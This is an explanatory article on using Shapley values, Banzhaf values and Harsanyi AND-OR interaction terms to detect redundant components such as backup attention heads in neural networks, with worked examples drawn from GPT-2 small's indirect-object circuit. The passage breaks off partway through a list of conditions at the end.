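# Shapley values and interaction indices for scoring redundant components in neural networks

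## Why removing one component at a time misses redundancy

The usual way to find out which parts of a neural network matter for some behaviour is to remove one and measure how much worse the network does. This test misses redundancy because, if several parts can do the same job, the others cover for whichever one is missing, and all of them score near zero. Shapley values and interaction indices are alternatives from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value divides a group's earnings among its members based on what each one adds to many different subgroups. An interaction index measures how much more or less two or more members earn together than the sum of what they earn separately. Applied to a network, these methods account for redundancy by scoring parts on what happens when many different groups of them are missing at once, which takes far more computation than removing parts one at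 a time.

### The residual stream and ablation

A component is any part of a network that one can remove on its own, such as an attention head, a neuron, a convolutional filter or a whole layer. Much of the evidence on redundancy comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, because their layout makes removal easy. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token's position the network keeps a vector, the *residual stream*, which starts as a representation of the token and then grows by addition. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write the two additions that layer *i* makes as

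x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Attnᵢ(xᵢ)

xᵢ₊₁ = x′ᵢ + MLPᵢ(x′ᵢ)

The attention term is a sum over several attention heads. Each head moves information between positions. Some of its weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, or "attends to", and others determine what it writes into the stream. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a block of neurons that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network rescales the vector, a step called LayerNorm, and converts it into one raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

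A head affects the rest of the network only through what it adds to the residual stream, so a researcher can *ablate* it by overwriting that output with another vector, the *replacement value*, and letting everything else run. The replacement value may be zero, an average, or the head's output on some other text. Later components then read a different sum and may change their own outputs, which causes most of the problems with ablation.

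Performance needs a number too. For tasks with one right answer and one tempting wrong one, researchers mostly use the *logit difference*, the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. Write *v*(*S*) for the average logit difference when only the components in the set *S* are intact, and *N* for the set of all components. The *single-ablation effect* of component *i* is then

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

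### A task with known backups

The best-studied case of redundancy comes from a grammatical task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Together these heads form the IOI (indirect object identification) circuit, which finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over. Heads are written as layer.head, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

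| Group | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Carry information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | Signal the same repeat by another route, through the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
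| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers (eight heads) | Add little in the intact model, and raise the logit of "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues did not expect to find the last group. Every type of head seemed to have several copies, so they ablated all three name movers together to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search for heads that directly influence the output, this time in the ablated model, and kept the top eight. Four of these already look much like name movers in the intact model. The other four vary, and some attend to the wrong name at least as much as to the right one.

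Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the hand-over in more detail, using zero as the replacement value and a single sentence template. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, although those heads directly contribute +2.52 in the intact model. A head's direct contribution is what its own output adds to the logit difference, excluding its effect on later components. After the ablation, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from +0.57 to +1.68, and that of the remaining 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, rose from −0.77 to +0.39. The backups therefore supply a little under half of the recovery among the heads. The rest comes from the other heads, mostly because their net push against the right answer disappears.

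Single ablations give little sign of this redundancy. The separate effects of ablating the three name movers and the eight backups sum to 0.67, but ablating all eleven heads at once lowers the logit difference by 1.30. Gong and colleagues found no such gap for a random set of the same size. Ablating groups of heads that share a label also misses the redundancy. Ablating the name movers together lowers the logit difference by 0.28, and ablating the backups together lowers it by 0.30, each slightly less than the sum of the members' separate effects. The extra drop appears only when the ablated group includes heads of both types.

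Gong and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, even a more sensitive measurement of the intact model cannot detect the backups. Let *q* be 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they are absent, let *a* be the activity of a backup, and let the output be *q* + (1 − *q*)*a*. While *q* is 1, the second term is zero, so neither removing the backup nor nudging its activity up or down changes the output. A head with no connection to the output would give the same readings. The output depends on *a* only when *q* drops to 0. Real backups are less dormant than this, and some trace of them may show up in the intact model, but the proof rules out any general method that scores each component from such readings alone.

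### Passive redundancy and self-repair

One component can cover for another in two ways. In *passive redundancy*, two components always supply the same signal, and one is enough. Wang and colleagues give the example of two identical parallel circuits that feed an OR operation, where either can fail without changing the output. In *self-repair*, a later component changes its output after the ablation, which offsets some of the damage.

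Suppose components A and B can each supply a signal worth 3 logits, and removing a component replaces its output with zero. In the passive version, both always write 3, and a later step passes on the larger of the two values. In the self-repairing version, B writes 3 minus whatever A wrote, and the final output is the sum of the two.

| Intact components | Passive: A, B → output | Self-repair: A, B → output |
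|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3, 3 → 3 | 3, 0 → 3 |
| A only | 3, 0 → 3 | 3, 0 → 3 |
| B only | 0, 3 → 3 | 0, 3 → 3 |
| Neither | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In both versions, removing A or B alone doesn't change the output, even though the output depends entirely on having at least one of them. Removing both (joint ablation) reveals the redundancy but not which kind it is, because the final outputs of the two versions match in every row. Any score computed from outputs alone, including a Shapley value, is therefore the same for both versions.

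To distinguish passive redundancy from self-repair, one has to look at B itself. Gong and colleagues did this for the IOI circuit by ablating the name movers while *freezing* the backups, which means holding them at their outputs from the intact run so that they could not respond. The same procedure leaves the output at 3 in the passive toy case and lowers it to 0 in the self-repairing one. In GPT-2 small, freezing the eight backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so at least part of their compensation is self-repair.

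Ablating a component can also have no effect even when no other component backs it up. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), an early study of self-repair, considers an output *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* normally equals some input *u* and *f* is the response of a later component. In self-repair, *f* is 0 while *x* is intact and becomes *u* when *x* is ablated, so the output stays at *u*. If *f* is instead always −*x*, the later component cancels *x*, and the output is 0 whether or not *x* is ablated.

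### How researchers have measured self-repair

The IOI result concerned one narrow task, and *The Hydra Effect* ablated whole layers on a dataset of facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether the same thing happens to individual heads on ordinary text, the kind the models were trained on. Their measure compares the loss one would expect with the loss that occurs:

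self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families and sizes. It was partial on average and very noisy. For the same head, it could be almost complete on one token and nearly absent on the next, and on some tokens the network did better without the head.

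LayerNorm causes part of the repair, without any backup component. It divides the residual stream by a quantity proportional to the stream's norm. Removing a head usually reduces that norm, so the network divides by less and the remaining components contribute more to the logits. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They also warn that ablation may put a network into internal states that no real input could produce, and that some "self-repair" may be a by-product of this.

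The negative name movers offer a more specific mechanism for self-repair. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) showed in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7 mainly detects when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, attends back to that word and lowers its logit. Without the name movers, there is little prediction of "Mary" to suppress, so the head lowers that logit less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on the IOI task to the two negative heads, which work differently from the backup heads.

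Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further and argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that nothing switches on. They gradually changed the signal in two of the name movers from its normal value to the value it would take with the names exchanged, and tracked the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven responded roughly linearly, all of them against the name movers, and head 10.7 responded about seven times as strongly as the next. On this view, the opposition already exists in the intact model and deletion only releases it, much as B in the toy example follows a single rule throughout. The evidence from this circuit covers only ten heads, and the intermediate values support a smooth response more strongly than a strictly linear one. The heads' outputs still change after an ablation, so this is self-repair as defined above, and it hides importance just as well.

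Similar opposition occurs without any ablation. In five of the seven model families that Patrawala and colleagues examined, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had written. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this opposition cannot explain the IOI results.

Rushing and Nanda are not very concerned about self-repair in practice, because researchers who map a circuit mostly need to know whether a component belongs, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. That seems right for the strongest heads when repair is partial, but less so for borderline components or for narrow tasks like IOI where repair is nearly complete.

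### Larger groups, larger losses

Two other studies suggest that the problem reaches beyond GPT-2 small's name movers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has occurred before. Ablating the five heads with the clearest induction behaviour removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of that ability, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a "community" of 443 of the model's 1,024 heads removed 97.1%. Ablating a control group spread over the same layers, half of whose heads were also in the community, removed 90.5%, while ablating an equally large group from the remaining heads removed 2.9%. The ability clearly depends on more than five heads, but ablating so many together shows little about which of the others matter.

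In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten transformers small enough that every component could be ablated. Each had four layers of four heads and was trained to sort lists of three to seven integers, then tested on longer lists. In each model, Ye picked out components that ranked much higher by gradient (how sharply the error responds to small changes in their weights) than by single-ablation effect. Most were early heads. Ablating one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating each model's whole group lowered it by 43.8 points.

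This joint loss would be about four times the sum of the individual losses. Ye describes it as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure divides the joint loss by the average loss from one component, and the fair comparison is with the sum. The ten models contain 35 such heads, three or four each, which would put the sum near 11 points. The hidden dependence also varies widely, from large in most of these models to absent in at least one. In one model, single ablations slightly raised accuracy on average, while the joint ablation lowered it from 73% to zero. In another, single ablations lowered accuracy by an average of 9 points each, and the joint ablation lowered it by 14, less than the 18 points expected from adding two average single ablations. Ye could not have identified which models had the hidden dependence from the average single-ablation effect.

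Ablating groups of components requires choosing which groups to test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 2¹⁴⁴ possible groups, about 2 × 10⁴³, and a haphazard sample can miss the ones that matter. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by ablating the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. They found no serious mismatch when they ablated random groups or whole classes of heads. But a greedy search that built up a group head by head found cases where the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A useful score therefore needs rules for choosing joint ablations, weighting them, and combining the results into a number for each component or set of components.

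## Calculating a component's Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a set of rules for scoring players in cooperative games in 1953. Applied to a network, the method averages the results of every possible joint ablation, weighting each one by how often it comes up when the components are added in random order. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the outcome as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

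### Turning a network into a game

The players are the components to be scored, and a *coalition* is the set *S* of players left intact in one run of the network. The *value function* *v*(*S*) gives the network's performance in that run.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied this to the image classifier Inception-v3, with its 17,216 convolutional filters as the players. They replaced an ablated filter's output with its average over a set of images and did not retrain the network. So *v*(*S*) measures what the existing weights can do with some parts missing, not what a smaller network could have learned. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) used the same definition for the neurons of small networks and for the 256 "experts" of the language model Mixtral 8x7B, blocks of neurons that the model switches between from token to token.

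Game theorists usually assume that a coalition with no members earns nothing. A network with every player ablated may still score something, since a two-way classifier reduced to guessing is right about half the time. The Shapley values then sum to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), the intact network's performance minus the fully ablated network's, so dividing one of them by *v*(*N*) can misstate the component's share. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a small network that averaged 337 points in the arcade game Space Invaders. They read a Shapley value of 80 as just under a quarter of that performance. This is right only if the fully ablated network scores zero, and the intact network still scored 175 when they fed it noise instead of the game.

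### Three heads and six orderings

For example, a network might have three heads, A, B and C. A and B can each supply the same signal, worth 2 logits, and having both is no better than having one. C supplies a different signal worth 1 logit. So *v*(*S*) is 2 if A or B is intact, plus 1 if C is intact, and the whole network scores 3. Ablating A or B alone leaves the score at 3, and ablating C lowers it to 2. The single-ablation effects are therefore 0, 0 and 1, which makes A and B look useless even though their signal accounts for 2 of the 3 logits.

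We start with all three heads ablated and restore them one at a time. The increase in *v* when we restore a head is its *marginal contribution* to the heads already restored. This depends on the order, so a head's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all six orders.

| Order of restoring | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
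| B, A, C | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whichever of A and B comes first adds 2, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders.

For *n* components, with *P*ᵢ standing for the set restored before component *i*, the *ordering form* of the Shapley value is

φᵢ = (1/*n*!) × the sum, over all *n*! orderings, of [*v*(*P*ᵢ ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*ᵢ)]

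Many orderings put the same set before *i*. Grouping them gives the *subset form*, a sum over every coalition *S* that leaves *i* out:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here |*S*| is the number of components in *S*. The first factorial is the number of ways to order the components restored before *i*, and the second is the number of ways to order those restored after it. For head A, the four coalitions are the empty one, {B}, {C} and {B, C}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Restoring A adds 2, 0, 2 and 0 to their values, so its Shapley value is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, as before.

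The factorials give every coalition size the same total weight, 1/*n*, because *i* is equally likely to take any position in a random ordering. Coalitions of the same size share that weight equally. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the one coalition that contains all 143 other heads therefore has as much weight as all the coalitions of 71 heads combined. An exact calculation needs *v* for all 2ⁿ coalitions, which takes 8 runs here but is infeasible for 144 heads, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample of orderings.

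### What the axioms mean for heads and neurons

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only score with certain reasonable properties. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists Shapley's 1953 axioms as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) uses the four that most authors now list: efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity.

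*Efficiency* means that the scores sum to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), the difference in performance between having all the components and having none. The Shapley values of A, B and C sum to 3, while their single-ablation effects sum to 1.

*Symmetry* means that two components get the same score if restoring either one has the same effect on every coalition that lacks both. Interchangeable copies of a head therefore always get the same score.

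A *null player* is a component that makes no difference to any coalition, such as Ghorbani and Zou's example of a neuron whose parameters are all zero. By axiom, it must score zero. Being a null player is a much stronger condition than having no single-ablation effect. A and B have no such effect, but neither is a null player. A component that scores zero is not necessarily a null player, since a head that helps some coalitions and harms others may also average out at zero.

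*Additivity* requires that if the performance measure is the sum of two others, each component's score is the sum of its scores on those two. It does not assume that the components' own effects add up. With additivity, a head's score on a dataset is the average of its scores on the separate sentences, and its score for the logit difference is its score for the right answer's logit minus its score for the wrong answer's. Ghorbani and Zou imagine hospitals that will not share their test data but could each score a medical model's neurons on their own patients and then pool the scores.

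The axioms are enough to calculate the Shapley values in the three-head network, without listing orderings. The value function *v* is the sum of two parts, one worth 2 if A or B is intact and the other worth 1 if C is intact. In the first part, C is a null player and gets 0, while A and B are symmetric, so by efficiency they get 1 each. In the second part, A and B are null players, and C gets 1. Adding the parts gives each head a Shapley value of 1. The same method works for any network, because every value function is a sum of simple pieces, one for each set of components, which game theorists call Harsanyi dividends.

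Additivity is the most disputed axiom. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) criticise the use of Shapley values to score a model's inputs. They argue that the sum of two games is not especially meaningful, and quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, other rules satisfy the remaining axioms, including one that splits the total equally among all components that are not null players. That rule matches the Shapley values of 1, 1 and 1 in the example. But if C were worth 4 logits, it would give every head 2, while the Shapley values would be 1, 1 and 4.

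For scoring components, additivity seems easier to defend, since researchers routinely average performance over many prompts. Neyman also shows that the axioms single out the Shapley value of *v* even when applied only to the subgames of *v* and to their sums and differences. A subgame here is the same network with certain components permanently ablated.

### When single ablations give a different answer

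Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, show exactly where the single-ablation effect enters the Shapley value. Component *i* comes last in one ordering out of every *n*, and its marginal contribution there is its single-ablation effect. So

φᵢ = (1/*n*) × (single-ablation effect of *i*) + (the part from orderings in which *i* is not last)

For head A, the single-ablation part is zero, and the whole value of 1 comes from the other orderings. Single-ablation effects are not Shapley values in general, because components usually interact. But the two scores are equal for any component that adds the same amount to every coalition, as C does. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that single-ablation effects cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case, which is too strong as they state the condition. Their own paper contains a game in which every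 player's contribution is the same for every coalition.

Efficiency gives a quick check on single-ablation effects, because the Shapley values must sum to the effect of ablating all the players at once. For GPT-2 small's eleven name movers and backups, that effect is 1.30 in a game where only those heads are players and the rest of the network always stays intact. The single-ablation effects that Gong and colleagues measured sum to 0.67, about half of that. Single-ablation effects can also sum to more than the total. If a 2-logit signal needs both of two heads, ablating either one removes the whole signal, so each head has a single-ablation effect of 2 but a Shapley value of 1.

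Zero can be the correct score for a redundant part. *Feature Importance* (2023) gives the example of an input that duplicates another, which one can drop without losing accuracy. But a zero score doesn't show whether the part can do the job, only that the model can do without it. The paper also warns that an input with no functional relationship to the outcome can have a large Shapley value. This happens when the value function credits an input with what it reveals about other inputs. It does not happen when one ablates parts of a fixed network, because a head with no path to the output is a null player.

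### How copies share the credit

If *k* heads, rather than two, can each supply the 2-logit signal, only the first one restored in any ordering adds anything. Each is equally likely to be first, so each has a Shapley value of 2/*k*. With four copies, each scores 0.5, half as much as C, although removing all four would have twice the effect of removing C. With twenty copies, each scores 0.1. Heavy redundancy can therefore push every copy's score close to zero under the Shapley value too, though more gradually than under single ablation.

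Adding copies of an input can also reverse a ranking. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, consider an outcome that is true when *f*₁ is true and at least one of *f*₂ and *f*₃ is true. They define *v* as the information a set of these inputs gives about the outcome. The Shapley values are 0.65 for *f*₁ and 0.15 for each of the others. After three copies of *f*₁ are added, *f*₁ and its copies each score 0.15, though their scores still sum to about 0.60. *f*₂ and *f*₃ rise to 0.18 and become the top-ranked inputs.

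The *Banzhaf value* dilutes individual copies faster. It is the plain average of a component's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the others:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

A copy adds 2 logits only when the other *k* − 1 copies are all missing. This is true of one in every 2ᵏ⁻¹ coalitions, so its Banzhaf value is 2/2ᵏ⁻¹.

| Copies | Single-ablation effect, each | Shapley, each | Shapley, group total | Banzhaf, each | Banzhaf, group total |
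|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.125 |

The group totals differ because every ordering has exactly one first copy, so under the Shapley value some member of the group always gets the 2 logits. Under the Banzhaf value, no copy gets credit in a coalition that contains two or more copies, and such coalitions become more common as the number of copies grows. A group's Banzhaf total can therefore be tiny either because the group does little or because it has many members.

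Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. They study data markets, where a seller might copy a dataset and pose as several people to earn more. Splitting a player into *k* exact copies multiplies its Banzhaf total by *k*/2ᵏ⁻¹, so the total is unchanged for two copies, halved for four, and approaches zero as *k* grows. Han and colleagues count this as a strength because it removes the reward for copying, but it is a weakness when looking for backup heads.

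The copies' total Shapley value remains informative, but it can change as copies are added. With more copies, the first one to be restored tends to come earlier in the order, when fewer other components are present, so the total shifts towards what the component adds alone. Han and colleagues give an example of a player that adds 3 alone, 2 on average alongside one other player, and 1 alongside two. Its Shapley value is 2, but duplicating it raises the pair's total to 7/3, and further copies bring the total closer to 3. In the example from Catav and colleagues, *f*₁ adds more when the other inputs are present, so its total falls slightly, from 0.65 to about 0.60.

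A group total is of little use unless we know which heads belong to the group, and Shapley values alone do not show this. Four copies that share a 2-logit signal get 0.5 each, and so do four unrelated heads that each add 0.5. Ablating one head at a time distinguishes the two cases, because removing a copy has no effect while removing an unrelated head has an effect of 0.5. A Shapley value well above the single-ablation effect therefore suggests that a head is redundant, but does not show which other heads can replace it.

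Catav and colleagues avoid dilution by scoring each input by its *largest* marginal contribution to any coalition. Every copy then scores 2, however many there are, and C scores 1. The scores no longer sum to the total, and because each depends on a single coalition, one unusual run can distort it. The method also assumes that adding a part never lowers *v*, which is false for heads like the negative name movers. Catav and colleagues designed it for tasks such as finding all the genes related to a disease, which they distinguish from explaining a particular model.

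The Banzhaf value has a different advantage, which is robustness to noise in *v*. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, compared scores for the usefulness of training examples, where *v* is noisy because training is partly random. They prove that, among scores that meet all of Shapley's axioms except efficiency, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest errors in *v* before two examples can swap ranks. They also note that many uses need only a ranking, so the scores don't have to sum to a fixed total. Without efficiency, though, the scores of redundant heads may not add up to the group's total.

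### The objection to averaging over damaged networks

The main objection to all these averages is that most of the networks in them are badly damaged. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a head's Shapley value puts about nine tenths of its weight on coalitions that lack at least 15 of the other 143 heads. The Banzhaf value puts about 95% of its weight on coalitions that contain 60 to 83 of them. The model was not trained to run with so many heads missing, and nobody uses it that way.

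Kumar and colleagues raise this problem for inputs. Suppose a model's third input is always the product of the first two. Changing the third while holding the others fixed gives the model a combination that never occurred in training, and its response may have nothing to do with what it learned. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes misleading Shapley scores partly to such sets, arguing that an explanation should exclude some of the coalitions that game theory allows. Both papers are about inputs, but *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring inputs, training data and components are versions of one problem. The objection does seem to carry over to components, because a late head in a half-ablated network reads a residual stream unlike any it received in training.

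Damage can also change the scores by stopping the network from working. Ghorbani and Zou found that performance drops to almost nothing once enough filters are missing, so restoring one more makes no difference. If the three-head network also has an early component D, without which nothing works, A adds its 2 logits only when D is already back and B is not. This happens in one ordering out of six. The Shapley values become 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B, 1/2 for C and 11/6 for D. A and B used to tie with C and now rank below it, although their role relative to C has not changed.

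Kumar and colleagues also doubt that an average over all orderings is a sensible summary, even without such damage. In an example they borrow from work on how people explain things, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, since neither mutation is necessary. Counting a long-winged beetle as 1, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, whereas removing one factor at a time gives 1 for the temperature and 0 for each mutation. On this view, the single-removal scores are closer to a good explanation.

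Redundancy shows only when a component's substitutes are removed. We can see that the two mutations matter by looking at beetles with only one or neither. Likewise, the evidence for backup heads and name movers comes from runs in which some of these heads are disabled.

Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network shows both a benefit and a drawback of Shapley values. Ablating neuron 0 alone had almost no effect, yet it had the highest Shapley value of any neuron. It triggers the "no action" move, and a connection from the neuron to itself suppresses it. Ablating this self-connection made the network freeze, but also ablating a connection from an input to neuron 0 restored normal play. Joint ablations thus revealed a role that single-neuron ablations had missed, though the cause was an interaction between two connections rather than backup copies. The input connection also got a large negative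 Shapley value, even though removing it alone changed little. That score is misleading as a description of the intact network, because the connection does harm only when the self-connection is missing.

One response is to allow fewer orderings. Kumar and colleagues discuss a variant of the Shapley value that restores causes before their effects. For heads, this could mean always restoring earlier layers first. But if A is in an earlier layer than B, A then gets the full 2 logits and B gets none, which again hides the backup. Limiting the players may be a better way to reduce the damage. If only the name movers and their backups are in the game, no run lacks more than 11 of the 144 heads. But the researcher then has to choose those heads in advance, and any backup left out stays intact in every run and can keep compensating for the others.

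## Splitting a network's output into AND and OR terms

A Shapley value can suggest that a head has substitutes, but it can't identify them. One way to find them is to score sets of components as well as single ones. An *AND term* is an effect that needs every member of a set, and an *OR term* is one that needs at least one member. Heads that can replace one another share an OR term, so a reliable list of a network's AND and OR terms would show which heads are substitutes for each other.

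### Harsanyi dividends

The economist John Harsanyi worked out the AND terms of a game in 1963. The *Harsanyi dividend* of a set is the part of *v* that appears only when all its members are intact, after subtracting what its subsets account for. For a single component A, this is *v*({A}) − *v*(∅). For a pair, it is

*d*({A, B}) = *v*({A, B}) − *v*({A}) − *v*({B}) + *v*(∅)

Larger sets follow the same pattern of inclusion and exclusion:

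*d*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) × *v*(*T*), over every subset *T* of *S*

Mathematicians call this conversion the *Möbius transform*. It loses no information, because the dividends of all the subsets of *S*, including *S* itself, sum back to *v*(*S*):

*v*(*S*) = Σ *d*(*T*), over every subset *T* of *S*

Substituting the first formula into the second shows why. For each proper subset *T* of *S*, *v*(*T*) appears once for every set that contains *T* and lies within *S*. Half of these sets have an even number of members outside *T* and half have an odd number, so the plus and minus signs cancel and only *v*(*S*) is left.

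In the three-head network, where A and B can each supply the same 2 logits and C supplies 1, the dividends are as follows.

| Intact heads | *v* | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 2 | −2 |
| A, C | 3 | 0 |
| B, C | 3 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 3 | 0 |

A and B each add 2 when alone, and the −2 for the pair corrects the double counting when both are present.

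Dividends also explain why the single-ablation effect and the Shapley value differ for A. Ablating A in the intact network removes every dividend whose set includes A, so its single-ablation effect is the sum of those dividends, 2 − 2 = 0. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its set, so A's Shapley value is 2 − 2/2 = 1. The shares are equal because a set's dividend appears when its last member is restored, and in a random ordering each member is equally likely to be last.

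### OR terms

We can describe the same network with two terms instead of four dividends. An OR term of 2 for A and B, plus a term of 1 for C, gives the right value for all eight coalitions. The saving grows quickly with the number of copies. If *k* heads can each supply the 2 logits, every nonempty set of them has a dividend, which is +2 for sets of odd size and −2 for sets of even size. One OR term replaces all 2ᵏ − 1 of these dividends, or 255 for eight heads.

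Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, give a formula that rewrites any *v* using only OR terms. For a non-empty set *S*, the OR term is

*o*(*S*) = −Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*L*|) × *v*(*N* without *L*), over every subset *L* of *S*

In the three-head network, this gives 2 for A and B, 1 for C and 0 for everything else. But using only OR terms has the opposite drawback, because a single AND effect among *k* heads becomes 2ᵏ − 1 OR terms.

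Li and Zhang therefore divide *v* into two parts, *v*_AND and *v*_OR, which must add up to *v* for every coalition. They calculate the dividends of the AND part and the OR terms of the OR part, and search for the division that minimises the sum of the absolute values of all the terms. This L1 or "Lasso" loss tends to push many terms to exactly zero. In the three-head network, the sum is 7 if all of *v* goes to the AND part, 5 if half goes to each part, and 3 if all of it goes to the OR part, so the search would correctly describe A and B as alternatives. Li and Zhang also allow the terms to reproduce each output with a small error, such as 5% of the gap between *v*(*N*) and *v*(∅), which removes many tiny terms caused by noise.

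### Several splits can fit equally well

Li and Zhang call a set of terms "faithful" if it reproduces the network's output for every coalition. Such a set exists for any *v*, even one made of random numbers, so faithfulness is no evidence that the terms correspond to anything inside the network. There are also infinitely many exact splits, because there are about twice as many terms as the 2ⁿ values they must reproduce. Only the preference for small and few terms determines which split is chosen.

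Sometimes more than one description satisfies that preference equally well. Suppose two heads are independent and each adds 1 logit. The obvious description is one term of 1 for each head. But an OR term of 1 plus an AND term of 1 gives the same outputs, which are 1 with either head alone and 2 with both. Both descriptions have two terms and a total size of 2. Li and Zhang usually start the search from an even division of *v*. The search would then keep the obvious description, but only because it started there. An OR term in the results therefore does not prove that two heads are redundant.

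The same ambiguity affects the IOI circuit. We can treat the three name movers as one player and their eight backups as another, with all other heads intact. Gong and colleagues measured a loss of 0.28 logits without the name movers, 0.30 without the backups, and 1.30 without both. Relative to the network with neither group, the name movers alone therefore add 1.00 logits, the backups alone add 1.02, and the two together add 1.30. At least two splits reproduce these numbers with the same total size.

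| Term | One split | Another split |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.28 | 0 |
| Backups | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Either group (OR) | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Both groups (AND) | 0 | 0.28 |
| Sum of absolute sizes | 1.30 | 1.30 |

In the splits with the smallest total, the OR term can be anything from 0.72 to 1.00, so the redundancy is real, but the outputs don't determine the exact OR term. They do determine the OR term minus the AND term, which is 0.72 in both columns and 0 for the two independent heads. The Shapley values are also the same for every split, since they depend only on *v*.

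The choice of split affects any statistic that counts or classifies the terms. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) applies this kind of split to four language models making legal judgments. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labelled phrases in each case as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden (for example, phrases about what someone other than the defendant did). An AND term counts as reliable only if it includes a relevant phrase and no forbidden one, while an OR term counts as reliable in proportion to its share of relevant phrases. By this measure, over half of the interactions were unreliable. But suppose one relevant and one forbidden phrase each independently add 1 to the score. Half of the total is reliable if each phrase has its own term, but only a quarter is if the score is split into an AND term and an OR term with the same total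 size.

### When a few terms are enough

If sparsity does the selecting, it matters whether real networks have few large terms. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that the number of large Harsanyi dividends is limited under three conditions, where the players are parts of the input:

- No set above a certain size has a dividend.
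- On average, the output score rises as more of the input is visible.
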